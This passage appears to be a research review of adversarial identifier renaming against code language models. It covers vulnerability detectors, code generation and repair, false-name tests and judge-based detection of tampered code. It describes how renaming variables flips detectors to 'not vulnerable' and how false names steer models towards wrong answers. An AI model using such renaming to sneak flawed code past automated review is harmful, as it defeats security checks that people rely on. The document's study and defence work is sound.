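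A looser test checks only whether the model reports any vulnerability at all. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 39% of the original PrimeVul files and 80% of the renamed ones. This increase could reflect better detection or a general tendency to flag strange-looking code. The test can't distinguish between the two because every file contained a real vulnerability, so a model that flagged every file would score 100%.

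Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running on GPT-5 and Codex running on GPT-5-Codex. The agents detected more vulnerabilities than the plain models on most datasets, and obfuscation rarely made them miss one they had detected in the original code. The main exceptions were inline assembly and virtualisation. They tested the agents on only 40 files, chosen because obfuscation had changed the other models' results on them the most. Li and colleagues summarise these results inconsistently, calling the agents substantially more robust in one place and almost equally affected in another.

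### Does the edited code still do the same thing?

If an edit removes the flaw, a "benign" verdict may be correct, and if it breaks the program, the attacker may have gained nothing useful. Sun and colleagues tested whether the edited code still compiled. They took PrimeVul functions that compile by themselves and applied the transferred strings to the 1,434 that CodeAstra had flagged. All 1,434 still compiled after the four insertion attacks, but only 1,303 (90.9%) did after renaming.

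Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to clashes with names from standard header files, such as `size_t` and `printf`. They describe their renaming as consistent within a variable's scope, but the template in the paper's appendix uses plain text replacement. That could cause these failures, since replacing `size` everywhere would also change `size_t`. Worse, replacing `len` could turn a call to `strlen` into a call to a function that doesn't exist. The compiler check could miss this error because it covers only syntax and types, with warnings about undeclared functions switched off. Sun and colleagues don't claim that their altered functions behave identically to the originals when run.

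Jung and colleagues did run code, but not the vulnerable functions, which have no unit tests. They applied AdvCodeGen's rules to 160 C++ solutions from HumanEval-X, a set of programming exercises with tests:

| Rounds of changes | Programs that still compile | Programs that still pass their tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

After the full attack of four rounds, the test success rate was 93.13%, so about one program in 15 no longer passed its tests. The average over all four rounds is 93.9%. The paper reports this average as 91.88%, which is actually the figure for two rounds.

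Even a pass doesn't show whether a vulnerability would have survived, because the exercises don't contain any. Some of the rules, as printed in the paper, can also change a program's behavior. One turns `if (C1) A1; else A2;` into a `switch` that runs `A1` only when `C1` equals 1, but in C, an `if` treats any non-zero value as true. The test `flags & 4` gives either 0 or 4, so the new version would always run `A2`. GPT-4o-mini may handle such cases correctly, but someone would have to check its output.

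HogVul is designed to preserve both behaviour and compilability, but the main paper doesn't report how often it preserves either. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of the reasoning in vulnerability reports, uses a more careful method. Two of its authors marked the lines that cause each vulnerability and kept them unchanged during 26 kinds of edits, including renaming. The test programs were self-contained, which made it possible to compile the edited versions and inspect them by hand. Keeping the marked lines unchanged protects the flaw itself, though an edit elsewhere could still stop the program from reaching it.

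Plain renaming is still the easiest edit to verify, as long as the tool follows the language's scoping rules. The 90.9% figure mostly reflects one implementation. If anything, doubts about validity weaken the evidence for structural attacks more than the evidence for renaming.

### How good were the detectors before the attack?

An attack success rate doesn't reveal whether the detector first found the vulnerabilities by recognising a flaw or by flagging a large share of everything it read. To check for this, Sun and colleagues gave five of their models 500 benign functions:

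| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Benign functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 16.8% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 54.4% |

CodeAstra flagged benign functions slightly more often than vulnerable ones, so its verdicts on these samples were not useful. The attack on CodeAstra nearly always succeeded, which shows how easily its answers change, but the model was barely detecting defects before the attack. StarCoder2 flagged 99.04% of the vulnerable functions, but without a figure for benign ones, that could mean it flags nearly everything.

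GPT-5-mini separates vulnerable functions from benign ones best, with a gap of 19 points, but it flags more than half of the benign functions. This bias towards "vulnerable" might explain some of its resistance to attacks, since the attacker needs it to answer "not vulnerable". The bias can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAstra has a stronger one and hardly resists.

The smaller detectors have similar problems. *UNICODE* (2025), the code and data release for the UniCode defence, reports clean accuracies for four models on its vulnerability data, from 58.13% for CodeT5+ to 64.13% for GraphCodeBERT, where random guessing would give about 50%. The same models reach 84% to 89% on a separate defect-prediction dataset. Jung and colleagues' detectors reached only 53% to 64% on Devign. In Li and colleagues' study, the models named the correct type of vulnerability in just 7% to 29% of the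 original C, C++ and Python files.

Detectors that are accurate on unmodified code aren't necessarily robust. On the BigVul dataset, Jung and colleagues' CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder detectors found about 94% to 97% of the vulnerable functions, and about 90% of their alarms were correct. These are among the detectors that changed half of their verdicts after GPT-4o-mini rewrote the code without being told to attack.

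### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a renaming attack on a defect detector clearly newer than GPT-5-mini (August 2025), though such a test may exist. The GPT-5 agents in Li and colleagues' study are from the same generation as GPT-5-mini. Later models are much stronger at programming, so the attack success rates for CodeBERT or GPT-4o aren't reliable estimates for them.

The nearest evidence comes from *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which tested how well models understand what short programs do when they run. GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on the original programs but only about 76.4% after renaming, while another frontier model was less affected. Finding vulnerabilities is a different task, so the drop there could be larger or smaller. Still, the result shows that a newer model can depend on names even when its score on the original programs is nearly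 perfect.

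## Do names also mislead models that write, repair and explain code?

A defect detector gives a one-word answer, so an attacker only has to flip it. Models that write, repair or explain code produce longer outputs, which a new name can spoil in many ways. For written and repaired code, researchers can at least measure success clearly by running unit tests, which check that a function returns the right output for given inputs.

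### Writing code from a prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, measured how small changes to a prompt affect code generation. They used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each prompt contains a function's name, its parameters and a docstring, which is a short text describing what the function should do. The model then writes the body. ReCode makes more than 30 kinds of changes, in four groups:

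- **Docstring:** typos, synonyms, different tenses, or a paraphrase made by translating the text into German and back.
- **Function name:** `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong`, `finf_char_long` or `discover_char_long`.
- **Syntax:** the prompt also includes the first half of a correct solution, in which ReCode renames the most frequent variable, inserts dead code, swaps operands or changes the type of loop.
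- **Format:** extra blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, split lines, or a docstring turned into comments.

ReCode makes these changes at random, with five versions of each. A model counts as robust on an exercise only if its code passes the unit tests for every version. Wang and colleagues then calculate the relative drop:

(normal pass rate − robust pass rate) / normal pass rate

CodeGen-16B-mono, for instance, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval exercises with the original prompts. It solved 21.3% under every change to the function name, so the drop was (30.5 − 21.3) / 30.5 = 30%. Averaged over nine models from 2021 and 2022, the drops were:

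| What changed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.67% | 75.31% |
| Function name | 41.61% | 46.59% |
| Syntax | 72.58% | 93.40% |
| Format | 43.30% | 45.73% |

Six kinds of layout change did about as much damage as six kinds of function-name change, even though layout carries no meaning. So much of the drop probably reflects general fragility rather than a dependence on what names mean. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax, but three of the six syntax changes rename a variable, so the total for that group can't separate the effect of names from that of structure.

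Even a change of naming style can alter the code a model writes. Asked to complete `remove_lowercase`, CodeGen-16B-mono wrote a function that correctly kept only the capital letters. Given the name `removeLowercase` and the same task description in the docstring, it wrote a function that converted the whole string to lower case.

A misleading function name can make a model solve a different problem. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the first line of a function that calculates the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers, and the model completed it correctly. They then renamed the function `even_odd_count` and changed its variable names to match. This time the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, although the line it had to continue still calculated an average.

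ReCode uses a fixed list of changes written by people. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model invent new semantics-preserving changes, write programs that apply them, and check the results with unit tests. They tested the changes on clone detectors, which rate the distance between two programs from 0 (same function) to 1 (different function). With CodeBERT as the detector, the average distance between a program and its altered version was 0.947, compared with 0.243 for changes from earlier work. They count renaming among the weaker changes. They didn't test code generation, but their results suggest that testing with fixed lists like ReCode's can underestimate how fragile a model is.

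### Repairing bugs

*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) tested program repair on 164 small Java programs with bugs inserted by hand. It produced 1,450 altered programs using eight kinds of semantics-preserving changes: renaming a local variable, a method or a parameter, adding a log statement or a `try-catch` block, inverting a boolean variable, switching the type of loop, and swapping the two sides of a comparison. Each renaming changed only one identifier per program, to a natural-looking name supplied by a language model.

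The models were five versions of PLBART and CodeT5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for repair. Each model proposed ten patches per bug, and the bug counted as fixed if at least one patch passed all the tests. Renaming one local variable had by far the largest effect:

| Model | Reported success, original | Reported success, renamed | Implied repairs out of 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 14.53% | 6.54% | 17 → 7 |
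| PLBART large | 21.88% | 9.91% | 28 → 11 |
| CodeT5 small | 19.35% | 8.26% | 24 → 9 |
| CodeT5 base | 24.81% | 12.28% | 33 → 14 |
| CodeT5 large | 23.66% | 11.50% | 31 → 13 |

Rabbi and Yang report relative drops of 50.5% to 57.3%. However, their repair rates can't be shares of 100 bugs, because those would be whole-number percentages. Every rate fits if they mistakenly added the number of repaired bugs to the denominator, as in 17 / (100 + 17) = 14.53%. The last column of the table corrects for this, which makes the drops slightly larger (58% to 63%).

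Renaming a method reduced the reported success rate by only 3% to 8%, while renaming a parameter changed it by less than 6% in either direction. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on identifier patterns from their training data, but this doesn't explain why local variables matter so much more than parameters. They used the same procedure to choose both kinds of names, and the models' success rates before renaming were similar on the two sets of programs. Testing both renamings on the same programs would show whether the difference is real or comes from how they built the sets.

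HEJ-Robust also shows that a similarity score can miss failed repairs. When local variables were renamed, the models lost more than half of their successful repairs, but CodeBLEU, which scores how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, changed by less than one point. The study covers only small models from 2021, so it is weak evidence of how often current coding agents would fail in this way.

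### Missing names and false names

These studies show that renaming can do damage, but not whether the model misses the information in the old name or follows the information in the new one. Shen and colleagues designed their Face/Off tests to separate the two. They kept each program's structure fixed and compared four sets of names:

- **Original:** the programmer's own names.
- **Similar:** natural alternatives with a related meaning.
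- **Placeholders:** neutral labels such as `func0` and `var1`.
- **False:** names from an unrelated program, matched by type and order of appearance.

A placeholder gives almost no information about what the program does, while a false name gives wrong information. Unlike the attacks in earlier sections, Face/Off doesn't search for the names that most mislead a particular model.

The tests covered four tasks. In matching, the model decided whether a description fitted a piece of code, so guessing would give about 50%. In completion, it finished a partly written HumanEval function without seeing the usual description. The scores, in percent, were:

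| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 71.46 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
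| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Every model scored lowest with false names on both tasks. On completion, all four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names. Shen and colleagues suggest that similar names can bring in associations that don't fit, whereas placeholders are at least neutral. They didn't test this explanation separately.

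The other two tasks were code search and summarisation. For search, Shen and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. CodeBERT scored 93.05 with original names, 72.77 with placeholders and 37.06 with false names. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 fell from 91.48 to 72.15 with placeholders and 47.21 with false names. For summaries, they measured how much the wording overlapped with a human-written reference, which, like BLEU-4, is a loose test. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 17.81 to 14.44 with placeholders and 13.73 with false names.

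Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, also found that code search in C and C++ became much less accurate when they replaced identifiers with placeholders or random names. They had told the language model writing the search queries to leave out identifiers, so losing exact matches between query and code isn't the only cause of the drop. Fine-tuning improved some models' overall scores, but the gap between normal and anonymised code remained.

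Shen and colleagues found the clearest difference between missing and false names when they asked models to choose between two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the program that had supplied the false names. Placeholders lowered the accuracy of Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini by at most 0.35 percentage points, while false names lowered it by 20 to 25 points. With false names, GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 92.84% to 52.39%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the stronger models could usually identify a program from the rest of its code when the names were missing, but false names led them towards a specific wrong answer.

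False names shifted summaries in the same direction. The summaries were closer to the description of the program that supplied the names than to a random description. They were still closest to the correct description, so the false names usually changed the summary only in part.

The effect also depends on which identifier changes. Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time and measured the overlap between summaries and references. The average score was lowest, at 16.78, when they changed the function name, compared with 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. Function names appeared only 1.1 times per program on average, less often than parameters or local variables, so frequency can't explain their larger effect. A more likely reason is that a function name is often already a short summary. In HEJ-Robust, by contrast, renaming a method made little difference to repair,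 which also requires finding the fault inside the function.

### Why warnings and extra training only partly help

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the summarisation prompt. The first added examples of renamed code with correct answers. The second told the model that names might have changed and asked it to replace them with neutral labels before answering. Each helped in some cases, but even together they didn't close the performance gap between code with original names and code with false ones. If the only problem were that the models didn't expect misleading names, the warning should have helped more.

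They also fine-tuned smaller models on code with placeholder names, or on an equal mix of original and placeholder code. The summary scores were:

| Model | Training data | Original names | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| | Placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
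| | Placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| | Placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on placeholders roughly halved CodeBERT's gap between original and false names, from 9.66 points to 4.66, although part of the reduction came from a lower score on ordinary code. Mixed training kept nearly all of the performance on ordinary code but barely helped against false names, so learning to work without names apparently doesn't teach a model to ignore false ones.

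Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found a similar problem in a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. He gave it obfuscated JavaScript with wrong names hidden in the encoded text, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. When he asked Claude to make the code readable, it kept the wrong names in all 12 runs across four versions of the prompt. In one version, he warned Claude that the names might be adversarial and told it to check them against the algorithm. Yet Claude often described the force correctly in a comment next to the wrong name.

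The wording of the task mattered more than the warning. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, wrong names appeared in at most 20% of runs. Claude also corrected wrong names in code that wasn't obfuscated. Keeping a decoded name can be reasonable if the goal is to recover the original source, so these results don't necessarily show that the names misled Claude. The study covers only two programs, and its single author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong.

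### When the answer is in the code

Shen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify a variable's type when they shouldn't need its name. They chose 317 Python variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and then has items appended to it must be a list. They removed type annotations and similar hints, then asked three models to pick each variable's type from 15 options.

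| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| False | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with false names than with placeholders, the opposite of what one would expect if false names always misled it. The models therefore don't rely on names alone when the answer is easy to find in the code.

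However, this test changed only one variable per program, while the main Face/Off tests changed every local name they safely could. The smaller effect could come partly from the smaller change. Most of the types were also simple, such as numbers and strings, and the models nearly always got these right. A fairer comparison would change the same number of names in both tests and include types that are harder to infer.

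### Do models represent what variables do?

Names may influence models because the models never learn what the code does. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used eleven *variable roles*, which describe how a variable behaves. A "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, a "gatherer" builds up a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far.

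Vasson and colleagues trained a probe for each role, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a variable has that role. They measured the probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a variable with the role than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the probes averaged between 0.906 and 0.913, depending on the model. When they replaced the variables' names with neutral ones in a subset of the test, the average fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. A classifier that used only the names fell to 0.492, no better than chance.

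So the models do represent something about a variable's behaviour that doesn't depend on its name, but the representation is imprecise. When Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81% to 88% of the time. But the drop was usually too small to cross the cut-off chosen beforehand, so the probes still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role.

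Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it to answer. Vasson and colleagues added role-related patterns to models' activations while the models wrote code. This often changed the roles of variables in the output, but it also broke many programs. When they counted only changes that left the code passing its tests, these patterns had no clear advantage over random ones. The renaming test used neutral names and left all other identifiers unchanged, so it doesn't show how the representations respond to false names.

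### Giving the model a graph

If models give too little weight to structure, supplying the structure directly might help. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CGBridge, which does this by turning a program into a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, such as conditions and assignments, and the edges show which pieces contain others, what can run next, and how values move between variables. A trained module compresses the graph into 32 vectors, which the language model receives along with the code. The language model doesn't change during training.

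Chen and colleagues replaced function names and internal variables with random identifiers and asked for summaries, which another language model scored from 0 to 4. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the scores were:

| Version | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on text | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph written out as text | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
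| CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

CGBridge lost almost nothing, the model without fine-tuning lost 2.5%, and the version fine-tuned on text lost 15.2%. Fine-tuning therefore caused most of the gap between CGBridge and the fine-tuned version. The smaller 1.5B model showed the same pattern, losing 1.6% with CGBridge, 4.1% without fine-tuning and 17.2% with it.

A possible explanation is that fine-tuning on ordinary code teaches a model to take words from the names, because good summaries often contain those words. The Face/Off results fit this explanation, since placeholders reduced the summary scores of the fine-tuned models by 26% to 39% and those of the larger, prompt-only models by 14% to 20%. The two groups also differ in size and training, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

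Writing the graph out as text made the model more sensitive to renaming. The text may repeat each random name many times, once for each piece of code that contains it. CGBridge also includes the text of each node when it builds the graph, so its input contains names too. Its advantage probably comes from how it combines names with structure, but Chen and colleagues don't test it with natural but false names.

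### Is it a mistake to rely on names?

Relying on names is usually sensible because they normally match the code's structure. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find certain defects faster.

An invented calculation shows why training could lead a model to trust names over code. Suppose names are right 99% of the time and the model's reading of the code alone is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the name is

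(0.99 × 0.20) / (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 96%

Following the name is the better choice for this model. But if it read the code correctly 99.9% of the time, the same calculation would give about 9%, and it should follow the code instead. A model that reads code better should therefore give names less weight when they conflict with the program.

Whether a model benefits from relying on names also depends on where the code comes from. Names may be right 99% of the time in ordinary projects, but an attacker can make them wrong every time. Relying on names can therefore improve accuracy on ordinary code yet produce the wrong answer on almost every program an attacker submits. This is the strongest reason to treat such reliance as a security problem.

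### Accidents and attacks

Code can have unhelpful names without anyone trying to mislead a model. Programmers choose poor names, tools shorten names to make web pages load faster, and decompilers rebuild programs whose original names are lost. ReCode imitates such ordinary variation, and Face/Off's placeholders resemble the names in some decompiled code. Neither study estimates how often unhelpful names cause models to fail in real projects, which would require a representative sample of code and names.

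ReCode's robust pass rate partly reflects an attacker's freedom to try many renamings, because one failure among many versions is enough to fail the exercise. But ReCode chooses those versions at random and never uses the model's answers to find worse ones. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Face/Off's false names come closer to an attack, but they too come from randomly chosen programs. (Because those names come from real code, they may also look natural to a defence that searches for strange names.)

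*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), which introduced the DAMP attack, shows that an attacker can make a model give a chosen wrong answer by renaming a single variable. The model was asked to name a Java method that replaces special characters in a string, and it originally suggested `escape`. The researchers had picked two wrong answers in advance, `contains` and `done`. Renaming the method's parameter from `txt` to `expres` made the model suggest `contains`, and renaming it to `claimed` made it suggest `done`. Neither new name is obviously related to the answer it triggered, so a programmer would be unlikely to cause these particular errors by accident.

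## Can a language model tell that code has been tampered with?

A misleading name often looks odd to a programmer, even if the program runs exactly as before. EP-Shield uses a language model to judge how natural the names in a piece of code are and, if they look suspicious, to rewrite them before the code goes to the victim model. This works only if the judge catches most altered code without flagging much ordinary code.

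Researchers call this use of a language model *LLM-as-a-judge*. The model assesses a piece of work against criteria written in plain language. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies that use such judges in software engineering, most of which assess code written by other models. Judges are less commonly used to look for signs of an attack.

### Two questions and a mark

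Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of programs, each made up of an original and a version with different names. The prompt asked two questions about the new names:

- How closely does the name relate to its role in the program?
- Would an experienced programmer find the name reasonable, and might it appear in normal code?

GPT-4 first wrote a short analysis, so that it would consider the names before scoring them. It then gave a single *naturalness score* (NES in the paper) from 1 to 5 that covered both questions. A 5 means the new names fit their roles and look ordinary, and a 1 means they do very badly on both counts.

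In one example, an attack changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method name `copy` to `create`, and GPT-4 gave the altered code a 2. `Blace` isn't a word, so a spell checker could have caught it. `create` is a good name on its own, but it clashes with the related function `copyof()`, so catching it requires some understanding of the surrounding code.

GPT-4 marked more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples in this way. Mu and colleagues then used half of the marks and analyses to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model that can do the judging without GPT-4.

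### Are over 80% of the examples detectable?

Mu and colleagues claim that over 80% of the examples from leading attacks such as ALERT are detectable, and they suggest treating a score of 2 or less as the sign of an attack. They tested every attack on nine combinations of victim model and task:

| Attack | Average naturalness score | Share scoring 1 or 2, lowest and highest of nine combinations |
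|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1.16 | 97.47% to 99.93% |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 97.09% to 99.65% |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 70.05% to 95.95% |
| Beam-Attack | 2.33 | 53.05% to 90.17% |

The claim clearly holds for MHM and WIR-Random, which choose names with little regard for the surrounding code. For ALERT, it holds for clone detection and vulnerability detection but not for summarisation, where 70% to 76% of the examples score 2 or less. For Beam-Attack's summarisation examples, the share is only 53% to 57%. The paper also says that every attack scores 2 or less on average, but Beam-Attack averages 2.33.

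The highest share for ALERT, 95.95%, comes from vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, where the attack rarely succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 222 examples. The lowest share for Beam-Attack, 53.05%, comes from summarisation with PLBART, where the attack usually succeeded. In these two cases, the judge did worse where the attack was the greater threat.

One likely reason is that changing a single name is often enough to spoil a summary, as Du and colleagues found, and such a small change leaves the judge little evidence of tampering. But each task also uses its own dataset, so differences in the code could explain part of the result.

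### Do programmers agree with the marks?

Six computer science professionals, each with at least three years of programming experience, marked the same test examples for Mu and colleagues. The fine-tuned judge matched the human mark exactly 65% of the time and came within one point 95% of the time, close to GPT-4's results. (The 65% is slightly below the rates for all three tasks, which run from 67% to 84%, so it can't be their average.)

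This agreement is less impressive because most of the marks are 1 or 2. GPT-4 gave a 1 to between 75% and 97% of MHM's examples, depending on the model and task, so a judge that always answered 1 would match GPT-4 just as often. ALERT's examples are a harder test because their marks vary more. On these, GPT-4 matched the humans exactly 49% of the time and the fine-tuned judge 55%.

The within-one-point measure is even easier to score well on. A judge that always answered 2 would come within one point of GPT-4's marks for 88% to 99% of ALERT's examples. GPT-4 came within one point of the human marks 90% of the time.

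Mu and colleagues also ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether marks from one source tend to be higher than marks from another. They take a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of consistency. But a low p-value is evidence that the marks differ, so either they misreported the result or it counts against their claim of consistency.

Correlation with the human marks is a better test, because it asks whether the judge gives higher scores to the examples that people find more natural. Mu and colleagues averaged three correlation coefficients (Pearson, Spearman and Kendall), for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship:

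| Measure | Average correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.683 |
| CodeBERTScore (similarity of the two versions' vectors) | 0.437 |
| Edit distance | −0.437 |
| Average code similarity | 0.436 |
| Share of tokens changed | −0.300 |
| Share of identifiers changed | −0.210 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.041 |
| Perplexity | −0.028 |

Negative values are expected for measures of how much has changed, since bigger changes tend to look less natural. The judge clearly leads, both on average and on each coefficient. It also had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4's marks for the same four attacks, while most of the other measures only compare the altered code with the original.

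Part of the judge's lead may come from telling the attacks apart. MHM's names are usually much stranger than Beam-Attack's, so a judge that only recognised this difference would get a positive correlation. The paper doesn't report how well the judge ranks examples from a single attack.

### Other programmers thought ALERT's names looked fine

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), the paper that introduced ALERT, includes a user study whose ratings were higher than GPT-4's. Four programmers compared 100 short C snippets with their altered versions, with the changed variables highlighted. For each attack, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's averaged 1.86, while GPT-4's average ratings were 1.94 for ALERT and 1.16 for MHM. Wen and colleagues' three developers gave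 ALERT-style names similarly favorable ratings.

The six professionals in Mu and colleagues' study, like GPT-4, mostly gave ALERT's examples low marks, so the disagreement isn't simply between people and GPT-4. The choice of code may matter, since the ALERT study used C snippets of at most 200 tokens, while Mu and colleagues used Java. The instructions may matter too, since the prompt for GPT-4 called the altered version "adversarial", whereas the programmers in the ALERT study didn't know which attack had produced which version.

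All of these studies find that MHM's names look worse than ALERT's, but they differ on whether ALERT's names look bad at all. The claim that over 80% are detectable depends on whether they do.

### Why perplexity does badly

Perplexity is an older way to measure naturalness, and it needs no prompt. It measures how well a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average perplexity of the code is

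(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Predictable code has a low perplexity. A strange name should raise it, so the near-zero correlation with human marks may seem surprising.

One problem with perplexity is that it averages over all tokens, so a few odd names may barely change it. For example, a hypothetical function of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a perplexity of 2. If an attacker replaces three of the tokens with strange ones that have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to about 2.4. An untouched function with a probability of 0.4 for every token has a perplexity of 2.5, so a detector based on perplexity would rank it as more suspicious than the altered one.

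*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, with a simple model that predicts each token from the previous one. Of all the code transformations in the study, only renaming made code less predictable on average. This average was taken over large collections of programs, and perplexity varies far too much between individual programs to identify the altered ones.

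Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, found a similar problem when they compared perplexity with how well people understood code. For 50 Java methods, the correlation between perplexity and difficulty was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand, the older version had the higher perplexity only 47.4% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

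The highest token perplexity in a method, like the average, was not a reliable guide to the method's difficulty. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) used the perplexity of individual tokens, and Rong and colleagues cite evidence that these values can match the places where eye tracking and brain activity show confusion. But Rong and colleagues found that extreme values also occur at numbers, type names and punctuation, or where the tokenizer splits a word. Results also varied between language models. Measuring only the identifiers would avoid some of this noise, but Mu and colleagues don't report such a test.

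Even then, perplexity would miss names that are common but wrong. For example, `create` is a very predictable method name, so perplexity would not flag it on a method that copies something. Poisoned training data can evade perplexity too. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), which studies attacks that poison a code model's training data, removing the 2% of samples with the highest perplexity caught at most about 3.18% of the poisoned ones, compared with the roughly 2% that removing samples at random would have caught.

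Ordinary code checkers also overlook names. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), the tool Sonar still gave code an A after the researchers made its names confusing, but the scores that language models gave it fell noticeably. This supports using a language model as the judge.

### How often does the judge flag ordinary code?

A low score only helps to detect attacks if ordinary code scores higher. To measure the *false-alarm rate*, the share of unattacked inputs that the judge marks as attacked, Mu and colleagues ran the fine-tuned judge on 1,000 clean programs from each dataset. The rate depends on the threshold, the highest score that still counts as a sign of an attack:

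| Threshold | Clone detection | Summarisation | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44% | 2.23% | 0.58% |
| 2 | 6.07% | 9.47% | 3.91% |
| 3 | 15.44% | 16.76% | 7.29% |
| 4 | 64.30% | 60.52% | 62.27% |

The jump at 4 happens because the judge gives roughly half of all clean programs a score of exactly 4, so a threshold of 4 would be useless for detecting tampering.

The choice between the lower thresholds is less obvious. For ALERT's attack on CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the share of adversarial examples detected from 66.22% to 95.95%. Raising it to 3 increases the share only to 98.20% and nearly doubles the false alarms, so 2 is a sensible choice here. For Beam-Attack against PLBART on summarisation, thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 detect 15.94%, 53.05% and 74.97%. A defender who wants to catch three quarters of these examples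 needs a threshold of 3, which also wrongly flags about one clean program in six.

Some false alarms are probably unavoidable, because programmers don't always choose good names. In *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced developers to rate method names from CodeSearchNet, the source of Mu and colleagues' summarisation data. The names the original programmers chose averaged 3.53 out of 5 for Java and 3.25 for Python. Five language-model judges gave lower average ratings, from 2.42 to 3.04.

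One of the five was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a version of the model behind EP-Shield's judge, and it rated the programmers' names about 2.5 in both languages. Mu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge gave a score of 3 or less to only 16.76% of clean CodeSearchNet programs, so it seems far more lenient. But Liu and colleagues had their judges rate only the method name, shown next to names that language models had suggested, which may have lowered its score.

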